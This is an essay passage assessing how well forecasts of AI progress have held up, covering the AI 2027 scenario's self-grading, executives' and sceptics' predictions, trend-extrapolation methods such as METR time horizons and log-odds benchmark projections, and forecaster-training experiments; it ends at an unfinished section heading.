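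The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. To support the verdict on the largest training run, the grader first cited a model that had used less than a tenth of the predicted computing, then switched to a better example after a reader objected. The grader also changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was by then working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. The verdicts may still be right, but a second grader with no connection to the author might well have scored the essay lower, as happened with Kurzweil's predictions.

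The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo had underestimated AI's capabilities, and that specific technical claims did better than claims about society. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists examples of both kinds of claim. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots, that the chatbots would write notes to themselves while reasoning, and that they would then become agents. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifted people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological zones. He now says the propaganda did not reach the level he had feared and that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion. The contrast looks real, but nobody has published separate scores for the two kinds of claim.

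### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Instead of a hit rate, it used a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For a single quantity, this amounts to

$$\text{pace}=\frac{\text{time the quantity took to reach its current value in the story}}{\text{time it took in reality}}$$

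OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI didn't reach that level until October, six months after publication, so its valuation rose at about a third of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
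| Leading company's lead over its American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last outcome is Todd's figure for Anthropic. Revenue was the main measure that grew faster than predicted, and by 2026 even this aggressive scenario's revenue forecast was far too low. Among the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified progressed most slowly relative to the forecast. Its best score rose from 72% to 74.5%, while the authors expected 85%.

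The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was also well below the scenario's forecast, partly because the authors had set the starting point too high. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The authors then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the beginning, so the measure showed very little progress even though they believed AI had become much more useful during the year.

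#### What the average depends on

The authors estimated the overall pace at roughly 65%. Seven of their 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the value is 0.9 for each of the seven computing predictions and 0.6 for each of the other eight. The average across all 15 predictions is 0.74, but it falls to 0.66 if the five categories are weighted equally.

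The authors chose to average by category because they think computing power is a weaker indicator of AI's growing capability than other measures. That is reasonable, and they also published the other averages, but the choice affects the projected dates. In the story, the rapid takeoff begins around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 58% of the story's pace, it would begin after 36 months, in April 2028. At 84%, it would begin after 25 months, in May 2027.

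The descriptive predictions did better, and the authors judged most of them to be on schedule. Some were easy, and the authors admit that their account of how companies train models to follow written rules was "already true at the time we published". They graded others somewhat leniently. For example, they had predicted that programming agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams, and they counted this as correct in spirit although they saw no especially large use of either.

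#### The error in the time-horizon graph

*AI 2027* also included a graph of time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. The authors meant to draw a curve on which each doubling took 15% less time than the one before. Such a curve rises without limit by a fixed date. If the first doubling takes four months, then all the doublings together take

$$4\,(1+0.85+0.85^2+\dots)=\frac{4}{0.15}\approx 27\text{ months}$$

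A bug in the code applied the 15% to doublings of the *logarithm* of the time horizon instead. With minutes as the unit, doubling a horizon of 16 minutes gives 32 minutes, but doubling its logarithm raises the horizon to 256 minutes. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says the published curve therefore rose too fast in 2025 but was close to the intended one by the start of 2027. Neither curve came from the forecasting model released with the scenario.

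The grade depends heavily on which forecast METR's measurements are compared with. By the end of 2025, they were moving at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which AI automates programming by March 2027. The model is the better basis for the grade, and it already existed in April 2025, so it was not invented afterwards to improve the score. However, most readers saw the published curve.

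The authors paid two outside critics $500 each for finding mistakes in the model. After the authors corrected these and made a few improvements, one version's median date for fully automated programming moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and its chance of that happening by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

December 2026 will be a much harder test. In the original model's typical run, AI can by then complete tasks of about three working weeks (120 hours) at an 80% success rate. METR's longest measurement in early May was 3.1 hours, so reaching 120 would take more than five doublings in under eight months. Todd's forecast of six hours is a twentieth of that target. The target is also uncertain, because the newer model, adjusted to match the same story, gives a time horizon of about a year.

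#### The later grades

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%, and a fuller review in August put it at 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may be due to changes in method. By August the project had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where the result was poor. It had also dropped some old predictions about computing, which had probably pulled the average up, so the net effect is unclear.

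By then the biggest error was about public opinion. *AI 2027* expected AI to become much more prominent in people's minds, but the survey the authors had chosen to measure this showed no change. In the discussion below *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), one of them suggests leaving the measure out of the average because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That makes sense for estimating when AI will reach a milestone, but it would remove the authors' worst error from an assessment of how well they predict the world. The authors also felt that AI had become more prominent despite the survey result. A reader replied that they mostly hear from people who already care about AI, which is a fair point and the reason to choose a measure in advance.

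The scenario's section for mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects, was mostly a miss, according to the AI Futures Project.

Graders of other scenarios also use "on schedule", which is a weaker verdict than "correct". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that expected artificial general intelligence by 2027. It lists three as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade. Only one of the eight is settled, so the essay has hardly any track record yet. The grader wrote down what evidence would change each verdict, which leaves less room to reinterpret the predictions later.

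### Claims by company leaders and sceptics

Short public claims are easier to check than scenarios if the same rule applies to all of them. In the table, a prediction is right only if the whole statement, in its ordinary meaning, was true by its deadline. Most of the predictions' wording comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection that Jessica Taylor compiles and grades.

| Who | Claim | Made in | Deadline | Verdict |
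|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | March 2025 | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | 2024 | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Superintelligence in 2025 or "next year for sure" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce (a summary, not his words) | Not given | End of 2025 | Too vague |
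| Eric Schmidt, formerly Google | AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year | 2025 | 2026 | Right, or slightly late |
| Gary Marcus, AI critic | "No single system will solve more than 4" of a set list of tasks | 2025 | End of 2025 | Right |
| Gary Marcus, AI critic | Home robots "will be all demo and very little product" | 2025 | End of 2026 | Open |

Amodei did not specify whose code his claim covered or how to count it. Taylor calls the claim "false in the relevant sense" and does not accept line counts as a fair measure. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) also finds that the prediction had not come true by September 2025, and adds that Amodei expected AI to write essentially all code within a year.

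Musk moved his deadline for AI surpassing humans from 2025 to 2026. In 2024 he predicted that AI would "probably" pass any single human the next year. In 2025 he said superintelligence, this time defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and otherwise "next year for sure". Because he expressed certainty the second time, a failure at the end of 2026 should count against him much more than missing the first deadline.

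AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Altman's prediction as missed. But the short version it grades, "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", doesn't specify how many agents, jobs or companies. *AI 2027* predicted that in the same year AI agents would "function more like employees", and its authors graded that passage as fairly accurate, even though the two verdicts concern much the same events. Without a threshold, graders can disagree about whether Altman was right.

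Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Whether he was right also depends on the success rate required. By METR's measurements, he was right at a 50% success rate, since the best model had passed eight hours by February. The record at 80% was still far below eight hours in May, so he was apparently wrong by that standard.

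Given the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, Schmidt's claim looks right if the deadline is the end of 2026, but it may have come true a few months late if the year began when he spoke. Marcus's dismissal of Schmidt's July 2025 forecast now looks wrong, but it can't go in the table because it had no deadline.

Marcus's prediction about the list of tasks was precise and correct, but he was predicting that something difficult would not happen within a year, which is usually a safe bet, as forecasting "no tornado" was in 1884. Comparing him fairly with Amodei or Musk would require probabilities from all three. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is a better model for sceptics. Anthropic had said that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities like those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. The post defines this in testable terms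 and gives it a 6% chance. The forecast's Brier score will be 0.0036 if Anthropic is wrong and 0.88 if it is right.

At the other extreme, David Patterson said in 2025 that there was "zero chance" that AI would still be unable to do all jobs by the end of 2026. Unless such AI arrives in December, his prediction will get a log score of minus infinity.

### Why bold claims fail while most forecasts come too late

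Taylor's collection includes 12 graded predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. Similarly, one of the AI Forecast Ledger's five settled forecasts was correct. It was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Both collections have a selection problem, which Taylor acknowledges. People who make striking claims about the next few months tend to expect a lot from AI, and the Ledger is meant to collect the "loudest" predictions. A claim that something dramatic will happen by December can also be wrong only by overestimating the pace of change.

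Todd reached nearly the opposite conclusion in October 2026. Looking back over 18 months, he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

One case shows how both findings can hold. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a model from OpenAI's "o" series would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. A typical AI researcher, with a median date of about 2054, would have given 2025 a chance near zero and scored almost perfectly. But an OpenAI model solved one of the problems in September 2026, nine months after McLau's deadline and about 28 years before the researcher's date. McLau's forecast therefore scores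 worse than the researcher's on a yes-or-no question with a short deadline, but better when their dates are compared.

### Testing Todd's ranking

Todd's claim that most forecasters were too slow is well supported for mathematics and revenue but weaker elsewhere. Most of his numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where the largest surprises were on benchmarks that AI mastered unusually fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judges that the median forecast mostly "looks pretty good" on the benchmarks in AI Digest's survey for 2025. The median was too high on SWE-bench Verified, as was the forecast in *AI 2027*. A different set of questions would have produced a smaller gap between the groups.

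The place he gives company leaders is the least secure part. Panelists gave numbers for set questions, while leaders chose what to predict and when. Nobody asked Amodei and the superforecasters the same question on the same day. Readers will rate the leaders more highly if they remember Schmidt's claim about mathematicians than if they remember Musk's.

The size of the leaders' error also depends on whether it is measured in years or as a ratio. If a leader predicts that something will take six months and it takes 18, the error is only a year, but the wait was three times as long as predicted. The panel's median expert expected FrontierMath scores to reach 75% at the end of 2030, about 64 months after the survey. The best score was well past that within about 13 months, so the predicted wait was roughly five times too long. The leaders look far better than the experts when error is measured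 in years, but their advantage is much smaller when it is measured as a ratio.

Timing also helps the leaders, because people who expect the most progress score well in a period when progress speeds up. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He placed his own forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress stayed on the new one. If he had assessed the forecasts at the end of 2025, progress would have been at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, and the predictions by Amodei, Musk and McLau would all have narrowly missed their deadlines.

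Todd reports his own errors, which were mostly in the same direction as everyone else's. Of his five forecasts for the panel, three are within his stated range so far and two were much too slow. He also has a stake in the result, because critics had accused him of believing the leaders' hype in an earlier article. His ranking is good evidence that the usual complaint that AI is overhyped was wrong for 2026, but it is not good evidence that readers should take a chief executive's date and add a year.

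### Whether the skill carries over to politics

Nardo argues that the people with the best records on AI have been forecasting the easy part. They did well by taking trend lines seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. But what happens next depends increasingly on politics, international relations and the economy, and nobody can extrapolate a trend line to predict whether the United States and China will negotiate or how voters will react to job losses.

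*AI 2027* fits this pattern. Its technical predictions were roughly on schedule, while two of its clearest failures concerned Chinese policy and public attention. Respondents to AI Digest's survey also expected public concern about technology to rise much more than it did. Revenue is a partial exception, since it is an economic quantity and the scenario's forecast for 2025 was close.

But the argument rests on two scenarios with the same lead author, which can't show that capability forecasters in general are poor at predicting politics. Kokotajlo's political predictions may also have been bolder than his technical ones, since an internet divided into ideological zones was a stranger idea in 2021 than a larger training run. Superforecasters most underestimated AI progress, but they might do better on treaties and elections because they earned their name on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting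 Research Institute's panel could test that, because its superforecasters and AI experts answer the same questions.

Nardo also thinks that forecasts are becoming less precise, and points out that *AI 2027* offers two endings while the 2021 essay described one future. But Lifland says the authors included a second ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem too confident. A later change supports Nardo more directly. The AI Futures Project's dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down, so nobody will be able to score them if a government does step in.

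## Tests of trend extrapolation

Individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were no more accurate than the rule "the trend continues". Extending each AI company's own growth would have removed most of the error in the AI Digest survey's revenue forecast. Trend rules are also easier to test than opinions, because anyone can apply the same rule to old data and measure the errors.

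Many technologies get cheaper by a fairly steady percentage each year. Forecasters usually work with the logarithm of the cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line. Write $y_t$ for that logarithm in year $t$, and $\hat\mu$ for the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead starts at the latest value and adds the average change $\tau$ times:

$$\hat y_{t+\tau} = y_t + \hat\mu\tau$$

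Past changes also supply the error range. If $\hat K$ is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, show that the forecast error has a typical size of about

$$\hat K\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/m}$$

The first term under the root reflects random shocks, which add up from year to year. The second reflects the uncertainty in $\hat\mu$, which matters more in longer-range forecasts.

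The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year over 34 years of data, and the yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 15%. A one-year forecast therefore has a typical error larger than the fall it predicts, and there is roughly a one in four chance that the price will rise. A trend can predict direction better over longer periods, because the expected falls add up faster than the random variation. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at only about 5%.

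Forecasts based on short records need much wider ranges. In units of $\hat K^2$, the expected squared error one year ahead is 1.1 with 33 past changes and 2.4 with five. The formula doesn't work with three or fewer. This is a serious problem for AI benchmarks because models can master a benchmark within two or three years.

### Backtests on technology costs

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and Japanese beer. For each past year, they used only the five preceding yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. After the researchers accounted for the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs, the errors grew with the horizon much as theory predicted. Technologies that improved faster were harder to predict. DNA sequencing had by far the fastest fall in cost and the largest yearly variation, while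 American milk had one of the slowest falls and very little variation.

The test somewhat overstates how well trend extrapolation would work for a real forecaster. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear fall over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which ones to drop. Experts also did badly on nuclear power, underestimating its cost in the United States by a factor of about three for several decades.

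An earlier backtest by Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared several formulas on nearly the same data. The two best were about equally accurate: Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Nagy and colleagues made their forecasts by extending a line fitted to the past data, even if the latest cost was well above or below it. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest cost gave better short-range forecasts on average, so it suits year-ahead forecasts better.

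Neither study compared trend models with human forecasters. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng et al., 2021) compared experts' past forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with what trend models would have predicted. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer to it. However, both methods predicted too little progress for almost every technology. The six technologies are also not fully independent tests, because they come from one sector and many were helped by the same climate policies.

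### Scores that cannot pass 100%

A cost can keep falling by 10% a year, but a benchmark score has a ceiling. The best score on FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% a year later. A straight line through those two scores gives 78% for the end of 2026 and an impossible 116% for the end of 2027. Forecasters avoid this by converting the score $s$, written as a share between 0 and 1, into log-odds:

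$$L = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

They extend the log-odds $L$ in a straight line and convert the result back to a score with $s = 1/(1+e^{-L})$. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and the log-odds rise without limit as the score approaches 100%. The same gain in log-odds therefore raises a score much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

At low percentages, log-odds behave almost like ratios, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. Todd had been treating the rise from 2% to 4% as more like one from 10% to 12%, and he gives this as one reason his early forecasts were too low. In August 2025, he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026.

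The log-odds line is far more accurate. A score of 2% has log-odds of −3.89 and a score of 40% has −0.41, a gain of 3.49. Adding the same gain again gives 3.08, or about 96% for the end of 2026. By September the best recorded score was 94%, above the line's value of about 90% for that month.

Forecasters could also reasonably have started from a figure higher than 2%. OpenAI reported 25.2% for its o3 model in December 2024, and Epoch AI later measured 18.7% in its own test of o3.

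| Starting score, late 2024 | Gain in log-odds to reach 40% | Projection for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (best before o3) | 3.49 | 96% |
| 18.7% (o3, Epoch AI's test) | 1.06 | 66% |
| 25.2% (o3, OpenAI's test) | 0.68 | 57% |

The projections differ by up to 39 points, although their starting scores come from models that were only weeks apart. The starting score matters this much because each projection is a line through just two scores. Two scores give only one past change, so there is also no way to estimate the line's likely error. A careful forecaster in December 2025 might well have started from o3's score, since it was the best at the end of 2024, and the resulting forecast would have been much too low.

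The example also proves little because it is easy to pick a successful case after the result is known. The same method predicted progress that was too fast on MATH, the older set of contest problems. The best score rose from about 7% to 50% in the year to June 2022. Repeating that gain would have brought it to 93% by mid-2023, but it reached about 90% only in 2024. A fair test would first fix the rule for choosing the starting score, then apply it to every benchmark in use at the time, including those on which progress stalled.

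### How METR's time horizons are growing

Time horizons have no ceiling, which makes them easier to extrapolate than scores. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates them. METR has 228 software tasks and recruits engineers to attempt them, typically with about four attempts per task. It averages the times of the successful attempts, but for 29% of the tasks it had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then tries the tasks, usually several times, and METR fits a curve for the probability $p$ that the model solves a task that takes a person $t$ minutes:

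$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ is higher for more capable models, and $\beta$ measures how much harder tasks get for the model each time task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which $p$ is one half, or $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter, at $2^{(\alpha-1.39)/\beta}$ minutes. The fit does not use release dates, so the method does not create the exponential growth that appears when METR plots horizons against time.

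METR's March 2025 data showed that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (METR, 2026). The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated that they had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling every three and a half months. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

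The choice of trend makes a large difference even over one year. The longest 50% horizon at the start of 2026 was 4.8 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Twelve more months of growth would bring it to about 16 hours at the old pace and about 52 at the new one. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the faster trend continued, and gave a one in five chance of more than about 40. *AI 2027* had used a curve that gets steeper over time, and a coding error distorted its published graph.

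Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The old trend implied a time horizon of about 6 hours for it, and the new, faster trend implied about 8. METR measured roughly 12 hours, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include both projections, so the result doesn't clearly favor the faster trend.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the human times. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such gaps matter. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore more trustworthy than the horizon lengths. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled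 engineers, but this possible bias has not been tested.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This could have made progress look faster while models' horizons were in the 2-to-30-minute range, but it can't explain the growth in 2026, when the best models were already well beyond that range.

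METR's original chart ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos model, whose 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the new AI tests that models designed to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because the tasks changed, the update may not settle forecasts about the original chart.

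Very long time horizons may not be a meaningful measure. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects, and its horizon would then jump far above any trend line. She thinks dividing projects this way probably won't work fully, because doing it well requires understanding the whole project.

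### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index without human times. It relies on item-response theory, the method by which examiners compare pupils who took different tests. In a simple version, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Because many models take several of the tests, the fit can put an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one on the same scale. This is the log-odds method applied to many benchmarks at once, so a single odd starting score does much less damage. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that a point on the index has no everyday meaning.

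According to *METR Time Horizons*, progress on the index also roughly doubled in speed. This makes it less likely that the faster trend is a quirk of METR's tasks, though both measures cover many of the same models and mostly use tasks whose answers a computer can check. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 extended the index's recent trend, so the result will help show whether the faster pace has lasted.

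### Horizons measured on companies' own work

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these measures greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Benchmark-based estimates suggest that the companies' models could complete tasks of more than six hours with 80% success. Naam calculates that these estimates are 33 times longer than the internal data indicate for OpenAI's models and 41 times longer for Google's, which implies task lengths of about 12 and nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts would predict.

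Some of the gap may arise because the benchmark estimates are not METR measurements but conversions of scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes. If the 80% horizon had doubled every three and a half months from METR's 3.1 hours in May, it would have been about 6.6 hours by then, a quarter of the converted estimate. The conversion can't explain the whole gap, because even the 3.1 hours that METR measured directly is about 15 times OpenAI's figure.

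A gap between different kinds of work is unsurprising, since METR (2026) had already reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. The two sets of human times may not match either. METR times recruited engineers, who may need hours to understand unfamiliar code, whereas OpenAI estimates how much human effort its tasks would take. If a job takes a newcomer three hours and an experienced colleague 30 minutes, an AI that completes it could get credit for a three-hour task on one scale and a half-hour task on the other.

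Some work tasks may also be impossible to finish without help, for example because nobody supplied a key piece of information. If 15% of tasks are like this, an AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Such tasks lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of how much the success rate matters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's type of curve to those shares, using the midpoint of each time band.

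| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and it hardly grew in seven months, which supports his claim of slow progress. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, a rate between METR's old and new trends. A curve through two points gives only rough estimates, especially for the 80% horizons, which are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. Still, the same data can show near-stagnation or rapid growth, depending on the success rate a forecaster chooses.

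The figures also suggest that task length explains less of agents' success at OpenAI than on METR's benchmark. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing the code that runs finished models. METR likewise cites a benchmark of paid freelance jobs on which price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with AI's success rate.

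METR's horizon measures how well a model does on self-contained, automatically scored tasks, while the internal figures measure how often employees can hand over work without having to step in. Running METR's procedure on a sample of OpenAI's internal tasks, with new timings of people doing them, would show how much of the gap comes from the work itself. Naam is right that a six-hour horizon doesn't mean an employee can leave an AI alone for six hours. His comparison is a reason to state exactly which horizon a forecast is about, but it doesn't show that METR's trend will slow down.

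### Abilities that start at zero

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation fails for tasks that AI cannot yet do at all. This is true of trends in log-odds, because a score of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, which cannot be extrapolated. His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025.

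Erdil makes the same criticism of economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of work that AI could affect (about 20%), the share of that work worth automating (23%) and the resulting gain in productivity. Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better version of existing language models, but thinks ten years is plenty of time for AI to learn tasks that the 20% figure leaves out.

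He would instead estimate how hard a task is from what the human brain needs to do it. He thinks AI companies already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but their learning algorithms are still worse than the brain's. He assumes that finding good enough algorithms could take up to 10⁴⁵ calculations, an upper limit based on evolution, and that each tenfold increase up to that limit is equally likely to be enough. Total computing so far was between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ calculations, and he expected it to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 tenfold steps, a chance of 16% to 20%, which he roughly halves to 10% to allow for errors in the model. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that each step is equally likely to be enough, which cannot be checked against past data.

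Cotra tried a similar approach in 2020, in a report known as Bio Anchors, and got a date for human-level AI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that she was roughly right about spending and chip prices but far too low on better algorithms. She expected them to add about 30% a year to what a given amount of computing could achieve, and the actual figure was about 200%. As a result, she expected the effective computing power behind AI to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that error compounds to a factor of more than 200. Her low figure for algorithms came mainly from a slow trend in one paper about an old image-recognition test, so her forecast still depended on which trend she extended, even though she reasoned from the brain.

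Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, and his warning is about forecasts more than a few years ahead. But the warning can also matter for forecasts of a single year, as with the Millennium Prize Problems. AI had solved none of them by the start of 2026, so forecasters had no trend in solutions to extend, although FrontierMath scores were rising quickly.

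## Experiments on what makes forecasters more accurate

When there is no trend to extend, forecasters have to rely on judgement. The best-known experiments on improving judgement come from the Good Judgment Project, the university team that identified the first superforecasters during the IARPA tournament. Its forecasters answered geopolitical questions that usually stayed open for a few months, so the results may not carry over to technology predictions made a year ahead.

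### Training and teamwork

In the tournament's first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people to forecast alone, alone while seeing other people's forecasts, or in teams of up to 25. Within each group, some people received no training, some learned to build scenarios, and some took a 45-minute course in probability. The course taught them to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

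| First-year group | Forecasts made in the first week | Forecasts made in the last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Among people without training, working in a team lowered the score by 5% in the first week and by 29% in the last. The first-week figures are the better guide for someone who makes a single year-ahead forecast and never updates it. In the second year, though, teams had a 17% advantage in the first week. Training had no clear added benefit for team members that year, so training and teamwork may provide some of the same benefit.

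Team members also received extra instruction in how to work together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being on a team from that of the instruction. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* finds that cooperative teams and teams that explicitly reasoned in probabilities did better, but teams weren't assigned to behave that way, so the behavior may not be why they did better.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the training experiment. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% lower than untrained forecasters' in successive years, a good result for less than an hour of training. The comparison leaves out people who answered 30 questions or fewer, so it could mislead if training affected who kept answering questions.

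In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes (groups of similar past events) had the best scores. This is weaker evidence than the randomised result, because people may use comparison classes more often on easier questions.

Comparison classes can also mislead forecasters. One question in 2011 was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their forecasts as the months passed. In December a fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, which made the answer Yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One surprise doesn't discredit the method, but AI may produce more surprises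 like this. It has already surprised forecasters who relied on the historical rate of solving Millennium Prize Problems.

#### The dispute over these results

Participants chose which questions to answer and when. The original analysis partly allowed for this by comparing scores within each question and controlling for the date of a person's first forecast. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data with a model that separates forecasting ability from those choices. The benefits of training and teams shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed.

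Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that choosing questions and timing well is part of the skill. That is a reasonable view of a tournament, but in most AI surveys everybody answers the same questions within a few weeks, so any gain from picking questions would disappear. Mellers proposes a joint experiment with the critics in which the questions and the answering period are fixed. This would be a much better guide to whether AI panels should train their members.

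#### Grouping the best forecasters

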